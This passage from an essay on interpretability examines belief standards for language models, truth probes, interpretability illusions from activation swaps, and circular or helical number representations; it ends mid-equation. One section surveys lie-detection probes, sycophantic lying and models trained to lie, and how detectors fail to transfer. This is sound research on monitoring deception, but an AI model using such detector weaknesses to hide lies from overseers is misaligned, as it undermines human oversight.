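Levinstein and Herrmann also think these methods are unlikely to work for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs. Consistency alone, for instance, can't guarantee that a probe has found truth. They do not conclude that models have no beliefs. Some critics argue that a model can't know anything because its training rewards it only for predicting text. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we still came to track the truth about many things because doing so was useful.

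### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, followed this up with a positive proposal. With people, we can find out which of two claims someone thinks more likely by letting them choose which one to bet a dollar on. A language model can't receive the dollar. Researchers can look inside it, though, and search for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for such a representation:

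- Accuracy: it is mostly right about subjects the model should know.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together logically, so that it does not mark both a claim and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects and kinds of statement.
- Use: the model relies on it when deciding what to write.

A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it does, the more useful it is to call it a belief. A probe trained with labels mainly tests accuracy, and CCS tests one part of coherence. Alice's opinions may be perfectly coherent even if some are wrong. The feature g is accurate only for statements without "not". The standard of use is close to Harding's second condition. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations that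 affect their output. They leave open whether models have beliefs in the full sense, since that also requires stable dispositions to act.

Uniformity does not exclude g by itself, although it looks rather like a naturalness constraint. It counts against a gerrymandered decoder, such as one that reads truth from one direction for geography, from the reverse of that direction for arithmetic, and from a third direction for history. But a linear probe for g also applies the same weights to every statement, just as a speaker who grew up with "grue" applies that word by the same rule before and after t. Uniformity excludes g only in combination with accuracy. We have to collect statements with and without "not", label them, and observe that the probe for g gets the negated ones wrong. This test requires more varied data, but it doesn't depend on any view about which properties are natural.

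Researchers still have to judge naturalness when they choose which domains to test. Negation is an obvious choice, but nobody can test every feature that might reverse a probe's answers, and some domains, such as questions that no human can answer, can't be tested at all. A probe for the property "true if people can check it, and otherwise whatever people would believe" would pass every test we could run and fail where we most needed it. To expect a probe to find truth instead, we need some reason to think that checkable and uncheckable questions are alike in the relevant way. Evidence about how the network processes both kinds could provide one. Requiring a probe to work uniformly across domains can therefore partly replace a naturalness constraint, but only for differences that researchers have thought of and can test.

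### Recent tests

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that only some models have a consistent truth direction, depending on how capable they are. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Most probes transferred well between these domains but failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together performed well again, which the paper interprets as confirming that general truth directions exist.

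A successful joint probe is only weak evidence of uniformity. Suppose a model had a separate truth direction for each domain, and activations in each domain had no component along the other domains' directions. A probe that summed the directions would work in every domain, even though the model had no general representation of truth. The paper's other experiments are more informative. Erasing directions from the activations separated general directions from those specific to one domain or shared by a few. The similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the activations vary, also predicted almost perfectly how well one probe transferred to the other's domain (R² = 0.98). So uniformity appears to be a matter of degree, as Herrmann and Levinstein allow.

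Probes meant to detect lies have done worse. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on a narrow set of examples seem to rely on style, such as hedging and shorter answers, though more varied training data helped. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts. It reports role-play failures and spurious correlations, and that the probes differ mainly in their training data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that standard detectors often fail to transfer between types of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

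Role-play makes such results hard to interpret, since a model playing a character who believes something false may not be lying. *Did you lie?* (2026) helps address this by testing detectors on models whose beliefs researchers have verified. It also compares models of different sizes.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers how a probe can confuse the correct answer with what the model says. If researchers train a probe only on cases where the model answers truthfully, the two always match, so the probe might be reading either. The paper's probes tracked the correct answer in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones. A probe retrained for each condition can learn a different rule each time, so good scores across conditions would not show that the model represents truth uniformly. The paper therefore recommends testing one probe with fixed weights under all conditions before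 comparing it with retrained probes.

Probes may not currently be the best way to catch a model lying. Anthropic reported in 2025 that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even for lies that researchers had trained it to tell. Its best method, asking a version of the model trained to be honest, reached 0.88. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) warns that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training set and worse than chance elsewhere. It also describes a recent lie-detection competition with a track for methods that can look inside the model. The winning entry on held-out data relied on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

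## A linear intervention that misidentifies the mechanism

A probe for truth may be detecting some other feature, so researchers usually intervene on the network to test whether it uses what the probe detects. Sutter and colleagues showed that such interventions prove little when there are no limits on the alignment map, but their perfect scores came from complex non-linear maps. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that a much simpler intervention, a swap along a single direction, can change a model's behaviour as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use that direction for the task.

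Let v be a direction of length 1. An activation's position p along v is a weighted sum of its numbers, with the entries of v as the weights. To swap along v, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then gives the base's activation the source's position and leaves everything at right angles to v alone:

h_new = h_base + (p_source − p_base) v.

The swap can only affect the output if the two inputs have different positions along v and the later layers respond to changes along v. If both are true, it is tempting to conclude that v carries the information through the network. But v can owe these two properties to two unrelated directions:

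- A disconnected direction varies with the input but can't affect the output.
- A dormant direction can affect the output but hardly varies with the input.

Swapping the activation along either the disconnected or the dormant direction alone does almost nothing. But if v points halfway between them, a swap along v also moves the activation along the dormant direction, because the inputs differ along the disconnected one.

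### A network with three neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a small linear network that copies a number. An input x gives its three neurons the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Let v be (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), halfway between the first two neurons. The base's position along v is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2. The difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (2, 2, 0), so the new activation is

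(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).

| What the researcher swaps | Activation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third neuron | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First neuron | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First and second neurons | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Direction v | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

After the swap along v, the third neuron still holds the base's value of 1. The second neuron, which is 0 for every ordinary input, now holds 2 and supplies 4 of the 5 units of output. The same happens with any two inputs, so v gets an IIA of 100%, the same as the third neuron.

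Swapping along v, which involves only the first two neurons, has the full effect, but swapping those two neurons completely has no effect because the second neuron then has its usual value of 0. A swap along (1/√2, −1/√2, 0) changes the output from 1 to −3. This decrease of 4 cancels the increase of 4 from the swap along v when both directions are swapped together.

### The order of two names

The first test on a real language model used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and the indirect object task, which Sutter and colleagues also used later. If a text mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave something away, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy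 the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which each part of the model adds its output.

Layer 8's MLP, a small network with 3,072 hidden neurons, sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used alignment search to find the best single direction among its hidden neurons, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped the activations along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that were not in the training data.

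The MLP outputs only 768 numbers, each a weighted sum of the 3,072 neurons, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation can't affect anything else in the model. A researcher can calculate exactly how much of a direction lies in those dimensions. The first figure in the table is the average share of the model's preference for the right name (the right name's score minus the wrong name's) that the swap removed. A figure above 100% means the average preference reversed. The figure in brackets is how often the model chose the wrong name after the swap.

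| What the researchers swapped | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The direction they found | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

Intervening on the MLP direction removed almost half of the preference, while swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened it. Without its disconnected part, the direction lost most of its effect. The two parts had similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, which fits the paper's proof that an equal mixture has the largest effect.

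The residual-stream direction worked almost as well without its disconnected part. Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so the researchers removed the part that doesn't affect the three main name-copying heads. They also calculated which direction would most shift those heads' attention from one name to the other. The cosine similarity between this direction and the one their search had found was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. This is good evidence that the search had found the real signal in the residual stream.

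Makelov and colleagues also ran a copy of the MLP with random weights, and added to the real model the change a swap made to the copy's output. Alignment search found a direction in the random MLP with an even stronger effect than the original. The direction's existence therefore doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a model, because the hidden neurons receive the signal and the output weights can produce almost any change in the residual stream.

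### Changing a remembered fact

The second test used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The conference version of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), describes 40 pairs of facts that the model knew, covering eight relations. For each pair, the researchers searched an MLP for a direction that would make the model give the second fact's answer to the first fact's prompt.

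The directions they found changed the answer very effectively. The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect on the answer. The activations for the two subjects differed mainly along the disconnected part of the direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.4 for the other part.

This helps explain why editing a fact can work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, as Peter Hase and colleagues had found. They studied a method called ROME, which alters one MLP's output weights so that the model gives a new answer. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention has almost no effect without its disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway,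 whether or not the layer stores the fact.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions will be common, but consider this a fact about distributed representations. Inputs make activations vary in many ways, and some of this variation can fall along directions that the next layer ignores, in which case even a good direction will be partly disconnected.

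Their example is the third neuron in the small network. Changes at right angles to the output weights, (0, 2, 1), don't affect the output. If we remove the part of the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), that has no effect, we are left with (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. So the test that counted against the MLP direction also counts against the neuron that carries the signal.

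The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder shorter than 1, which weakens the swap. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, the output is 5 and the neuron passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the drop larger, but in this example it eliminates the drop. However, v also passes when its remainder has length 1. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6, which is better than the third neuron. So neither version of the test identifies v as the misleading direction in this network, where the output is a single number that depends on only one direction.

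Both papers acknowledge a deeper difficulty, which is that we can rotate the axes of the small network so that v is one of them. On the new axes, v carries x to the output, a second axis is disconnected and a third is dormant. The original third neuron is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes, just as v was a mixture of the disconnected and dormant neurons before the rotation. Goodman's "green" and "grue" swap roles in the same way when a speaker starts with different words. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the calculation x − x + x, which copies its input in two different ways.

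Makelov and colleagues answer that a real model has distinct parts, and that attention heads and MLPs have been found to do different jobs. Treating the MLP direction as basic would require axes that mix the MLP's neurons with other parts of the model. They accept that the MLP could contain two real signals that cancel out, since some parts of language models do oppose each other, but they think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP along the way. Their best argument is the experiment with random weights, because an untrained MLP cannot have learned a pair of cancelling signals.

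Wu and colleagues also question the evidence. The MLP swap changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the share of preference removed can be misleading, because a model whose probability for the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25% loses about half its preference but gives the same answer. In these experiments, though, the model typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference cuts the odds to roughly 6 to 1. A low success rate is also normal for one part of a distributed mechanism. When Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in layer 8 separately, the success rate was 0% every time, although it reached about 48% for the heads' combined output.

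Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. The researchers trained and tested each direction on a single pair, so the direction only had to match an algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. The conference version, whose co-authors include Atticus Geiger, who also signed the reply, says the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the MLP direction for name order worked on new names and a new template.

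### Activations outside the normal range

In the small network, every ordinary input produces an activation of the form (x, 0, x). The swap along v produced (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that many common interventions have this problem. Suppose a layer's natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Unless the natural activations fill a box lined up with the axes, enough swaps will produce an activation outside their range.

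They then examined three popular methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and alignment search. In each case, the edited activations were further from natural activations than natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid. A departure from the normal range is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. It is "pernicious" if it switches on a hidden pathway, or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't test. Dormant directions are an example, since variation along them is by definition outside the normal range.

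Whether a departure from the normal range does harm also depends on the claim. In the small network, even the correct swap leaves that range, because (1, 0, 5) doesn't have the form (x, 0, x). It differs from the natural activation for 5, (5, 0, 5), only in the disconnected neuron. The activation (3, 2, 1) differs from (5, 0, 5) in all three neurons, but the differences cancel in the output. Both departures are harmless if the claim is only that the output will be 5, but the second is harmful if the claim is about which neurons produce the 5, because the output is now 4 + 1 instead of 0 + 5.

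Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to penalize edited activations that are far from natural ones during alignment search. In a language model with seven billion weights, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. The penalty should make dormant pathways harder to exploit, but someone still has to decide which inputs define the normal range, because a direction that is dormant in sentences about Mary and John may be active in other text.

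### Would a naturalness constraint exclude the direction?

The property decoded in the GPT-2 experiment, which of two names came first, is an ordinary one. The decoder is a single weighted sum, so limits on complexity would allow it, and positions along a direction have the order that Maley requires. A rule that allowed only individual neurons would exclude the MLP direction, but it would also exclude the residual-stream direction, which seems to be the correct one. Harding's standard, based on what later layers can compute, does not exclude the MLP direction, because a later layer could read the name order from the MLP's neurons with a weighted sum if it had access to them.

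A stricter rule could require that the next layer's actual weights respond to all of a direction. That would exclude the MLP direction, because half of it has no effect on that layer. It would also exclude the third neuron in the small network, where only the direction of (0, 2, 1) meets the condition.

The network's behavior without an edit is more useful evidence. Makelov and colleagues measured the MLP's output along the direction that the name-copying heads respond to. In ordinary runs of GPT-2, this output hardly differed between the two name orders. After the swap, it differed strongly and in the opposite sense, so the MLP supplied a signal during the experiment that it doesn't normally supply. This conclusion assumes that the MLP is a sensible unit whose contribution we can measure separately, but it doesn't require a theory of natural properties. In the small network, if we measured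 contributions the same way, we would attribute the whole output to the third neuron on the original axes and to v on the rotated ones. GPT-2's design gives us a reason to prefer one division, because the model computes the outputs of its attention heads and MLPs separately before adding them to the residual stream.

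## Numbers and days of the week

The GPT-2 experiments on names concerned a yes/no property, whether one name came before another. Maley's requirement that a representation preserve the order among magnitudes applies more directly to numbers, dates and distances. Language models also come closest to analog representation when they represent these properties.

The simplest arrangement is a straight line. If a layer encodes temperature along one direction, warmer days lie further along it. A quantity can also lie along a curve. The values still come in order, but two that are far apart along the curve may be close together in space. If the quantity repeats, the ends of the curve can join to form a circle.

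### Seven days on a circle

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day k at the point

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7)).

| Day | k | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
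| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, so adding n days means rotating by n × 51.4°. Friday is at 205.7°, and four more days add another 205.7°. The total of 411.4° is one full turn plus 51.4°, which is Tuesday. There is no need for a special rule at the end of the week. A network could carry out the rotation with multiplication and addition, because

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

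sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

No single direction can preserve this cyclic order. If each day were further along the direction than the day before, Sunday would be further along than Monday. But Monday also comes after Sunday, so Monday would have to be further along than Sunday, which is a contradiction. A line from Monday to Sunday avoids this only by putting those two neighbouring days at opposite ends.

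A linear probe can still distinguish the days. For example, it can detect Monday by testing whether the first coordinate is above 0.8, and two weighted sums give the full position on the circle. The circle is therefore compatible with the linear representation hypothesis only if the hypothesis allows a feature to occupy a plane rather than a single direction.

Strictly speaking, days are not magnitudes, since Friday is not greater than Monday. But Maley accepts that the second hand of a watch represents time, even though its positions repeat every minute. His account could presumably also allow a mapping that preserves which day comes next.

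### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such arrangements with sparse autoencoders. They grouped autoencoder features with similar directions, then searched for groups that can't be split into independent features or into features that never occur together. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among 1,000 groups on a measure combining the two criteria. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

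They then gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 questions about days right and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about what it would get by guessing, even though it had the circles.

To test whether the two better models used their circles, the researchers trained a probe to find a circle within the five most variable dimensions of the activation at the name of the day. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. A researcher who considered only single directions would have missed this structure, or described it as two separate features that don't put the days in order.

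The experiment is weaker evidence that the models use the order of the days. With five dimensions and only seven days, a probe could come close to fitting many scrambled orders too. Moving an activation to Friday's point could change the answer in any arrangement of the days that gives Friday its own point.

There is better evidence that the order itself is real. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for the shortest closed route through the average activations for the seven days. For every curve they fitted, this route followed the calendar. Only one of the 360 possible routes does, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

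### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described the activation for a number a as a combination of nine quantities, which are a itself and

cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point on the circle with T = 10, but at different heights on the staircase. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

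To test this description, the researchers ran a model on one sum and replaced the activation for its first number with the activation that the helix formula gives for a different number. They then measured how much the score for the new correct answer rose. These are the largest effects at any layer:

| What the researchers inserted | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the new number | 8.34 |
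| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The nine most variable dimensions of the real activation | 6.13 |
| A fitted polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered most of the effect of the real activation. Removing the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into an answer. The helix did less well on some other tasks. On multiplication by 1.5, for example, it scored 5.16, while the nine most variable dimensions scored 6.65, so the activations probably contain further structure.

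One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's controls closely resembles the scrambled thermometer. When they fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, inserting it had no relevant effect on the model. A formula with nine terms can't fit an arbitrary order of 100 numbers, though a probe with five dimensions has much more freedom to fit an arbitrary order of seven days. The helix test therefore excluded the scrambled order without anyone having to decide in advance that it was unnatural.

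### Numbers as strings of digits

A number's position on the circle with T = 10 depends only on its last digit. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found a separate circle for each digit of a number in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On held-out numbers, the probes recovered all the digits about 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%. A probe that placed the whole value on one circle was right less than 1% of the time.

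The models' mistakes fit this account. The right answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If the model stored only the total size, with some noise, we would expect 831 and 834 to be more likely because they are closer to 833.

Levy and Geva also moved a digit's position to the opposite side of its circle in Llama, which should shift the digit by five, turning 375 into 325, for example. This produced exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, although about half of the results were close. An earlier method that treated the whole number as a position along a line was exactly right less than 1% of the time. Llama therefore seems to use the digit circles to some extent, but it may also represent the same numbers in other ways.

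A string of digits, like a digital thermometer's display, is not analog, though Maley's constraint would still allow it as another type of representation. But if researchers required every interpretation to preserve numerical order, they would reject the description that best explains these mistakes.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does not rotate August's point by half a turn, as a circle of months would suggest.

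They used alignment search to find the part of the activation that holds the result at layer 18, then copied that part from questions about months into ordinary sums. If the model had rotated August's point, the copied result would not distinguish 2 from 14, since both stand for February. In over 60% of cases, the model instead gave the full sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. Copying from ordinary sums into questions about months produced the corresponding month. Even when the model wrongly answered a question such as "twenty months after October", it had often calculated the right sum. Copying the result into an ordinary sum revealed the right sum in 63% of these cases.

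Most of the addition at this layer depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The same neurons work on numbers, hours, days and months, and the circles they use have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 7 or 12.

This finding is compatible with the earlier interventions on circles. Moving August's point to October's makes the model add 10 instead of 8, so the answer changes even if the model never rotates anything around the circle of months. Like Artiga's cricket, the model uses the separate states without using the relation between them. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and one kind of question. A circle for the answer also appears in layers 22 to 25, so the cyclic order may matter for something else.

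### Logarithmic distances

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the order and spacing of several quantities with their effect on a model's answers. The study mainly used versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions. It covered 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

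Cacioli put each value into several sentences, averaged its activations at each layer, and measured how far apart the averages were. The study then compared these distances with two simple possibilities:

linear: |n₁ − n₂|

logarithmic: |log n₁ − log n₂|.

On a logarithmic scale, numbers keep their order but not their equal spacing, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. This scale fitted better than a linear one for all three quantities in both models, at each of the 16 later layers. For numbers in Llama, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation at the layers where it fitted best, compared with 14% to 32% for the linear scale.

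This doesn't rule out digit circles. All but one of the study's numbers from 10 upwards end in zero, so the study could reveal little about how the models represent the last digit. Cacioli cites work by Veselovsky and colleagues in which the distance between two numbers in a model also reflected how similar they were as strings of characters.

The models could often compare numbers written in different ways, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time and Mistral 74.8%. Both models performed at chance on durations and distances, even though the logarithmic pattern was just as clear. But these questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes.

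To see whether the models used the pattern for numbers, Cacioli trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of a number. During 200 comparisons, Cacioli moved the activations along the probe's direction, measured the change in the probability of the answer, and compared it with the effect of moving the activations in ten random directions.

| Model and layer | Effect compared with random directions |
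|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 (early) | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 (strongest logarithmic pattern) | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 (early) | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 (strongest logarithmic pattern) | 2.29 times |

In Llama, intervening on the direction had the most effect at an early layer, where the activations matched the natural order less closely. At the layer where they matched it best, the intervention had hardly more effect than intervening on a random direction. A researcher who chose the layer with the best match would have chosen the wrong one for this intervention. The difference was much smaller in Mistral.

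The evidence is preliminary even for Llama. At layer 5, the direction changed the probability by only 2.8 percentage points. Cacioli added this test after the planned one failed because its comparisons were too easy for the models. The probe also used 4,096 weights to fit only 26 values, so it fitted perfectly at every layer, and other directions would have fitted just as well.

More importantly, the intervention was linear and used one direction at a time. Layer 23 could use the size of a number non-linearly or through several directions together. The model might also have finished the comparison before that layer. So the experiment found a natural order and detected little use of it at that layer, but it didn't show that the model never uses it. As with Maley's statue of Tesla, the order alone doesn't show whether anything uses it.

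### Steering along a curve

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, argue that the shape of a representation affects behaviour. They tested this with university colleagues in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026). The company has a stake in these methods and is reporting its own work.

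Researchers fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 small steps, along this curve or in a straight line. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 radii from the centre, far from every day. Along the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order, while along the straight line they tended to jump between days that are not neighbours.

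Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's outputs deviated from those it gives without an intervention. For days, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across days, months, letters and ages, the deviation was on average 2.8 times as large along the straight line as along the curve.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* illustrates the same idea with a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. The model's activations represent the car's position along a curve. Moving the activations along this curve makes the car travel smoothly up and down the hill, but moving them in a straight line garbles the image or makes the car jump to another position. The curve folds back on itself, so a straight path can pass through the activation for a distant position.

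For this model, Wurgaft and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the curve and distances in behaviour, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The images are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation, because some agreement was inevitable given how they measured behaviour. They calculated the probability of each position from how close the activation was to the average activation for that position.

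They suggest that fitting curves to naturally occurring activations could help rule out the arbitrary alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues found. But a fitted curve still covers gaps between the observed points. Gupta and colleagues examined whether the gaps between days have any meaning in the model.

They moved activations around the same kind of curve in Llama 3.1 8B, but at layer 2. The output changed in seven steps, hardly changing near each day and then switching quickly to the next. It changed smoothly only when they intervened at layer 28, after which few layers remain to turn an intermediate position into a definite day.

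The gaps do not appear to represent times of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. Gupta and colleagues also found shifts like this, but they were at most 6.3° for clock times, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large as those for clock times. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

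Making a sentence less definite about which of two days it meant didn't fill the gaps between days either, as the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. In ordinary web text, the days also formed seven separate clusters once the researchers removed the shifts that the surrounding words caused for all seven days alike. They conclude that the days behave like seven discrete states arranged in a circle, though a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

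Discrete states can still be analog on Maley's account, as the ticking second hand shows. But the gaps between the days matter for claims about steering, because seven points don't determine the curve between them. The researchers filled in the curve by interpolation, and Llama doesn't seem to use the filled-in parts to represent anything between one day and the next.

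## What "natural" could mean inside a network

Maley defines "natural" by the order among magnitudes, which works for numbers and distances but doesn't help with nouns, names or truth. A constraint for networks in general needs a broader standard. Researchers have looked for one in the network's architecture, in what separately trained networks have in common, and in the concepts that people use. A standard can't help us find the right interpretation if we must already know that interpretation to apply it.

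### What the next component could read

In 2020, Pimentel and others recommended the most accurate probe available, because they wanted to know how much information an activation contains. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) asked instead how much of that information a particular part of the network could extract. They argued that the probe should have exactly the same design as that part. For example, the probe should be linear if the next component takes a weighted sum and squashes it, and should be an attention head with new weights if the next component is an attention head.

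They tested attention heads because no other part of a transformer has access to several words at once. For words i and j with activations rᵢ and rⱼ, a head computes

aᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ),

where K and Q are matrices of weights. It then converts these numbers into positive shares wᵢⱼ that add up to 1 for each word i. The probe uses the shares to predict a sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probability of a tree is

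P(tree) = (product of wᵢⱼ over the tree's links) / (sum of the same product over all possible trees).

An English sentence in the data carries about 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, and up to 27.7 and 25.5 from the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa. An untrained model with BERT's design gave no such result, so training made the information available to the heads. When the researchers forced K and Q to be equal, as some earlier probes had in effect done, the best English result fell to 23 bits. A probe simpler than the real component can therefore underestimate what the component could read.

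This is a good way to answer Harding's open question about which probes are plausible stand-ins for the later layers. It is also easy to check, because the network's code specifies the design of each component. A researcher can rule out a decoder because no attention head could compute it, without taking a view on what the activations mean.

However, a component that could compute something may not actually compute it. Pimentel and colleagues also tested BERT's own attention heads, with their learned weights, and none produced shares that closely resembled syntax trees. Several heads might each compute part of a tree, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

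Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the next component. Suppose a layer stores species and grammatical number, as in the toy network with four words. A single neuron in the next layer can't read the mixed property (singular and feline, or plural and canine) with a weighted sum, but an MLP with two hidden neurons can. So the mixed property is unnatural for a neuron and natural for an MLP. If we count all the remaining layers as one component, that component could compute almost anything.

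### Changing the coordinates

The architecture also affects whether the separate numbers in an activation have any special status. Suppose one layer computes h = Ax and the next computes y = Bh, where A and B are matrices. Let R be any invertible matrix. If we replace A with RA and B with BR⁻¹, we get

new activation = RAx = Rh

new output = BR⁻¹Rh = Bh = y.

For example, let h be the number of adults and the number of children in a group, and let y be the price of their museum tickets, at £2 for an adult and £1 for a child. Then B is (2, 1). We can choose R so that the activation becomes the number of people and the number of children:

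R = [1 1; 0 1], BR⁻¹ = (2, −1),

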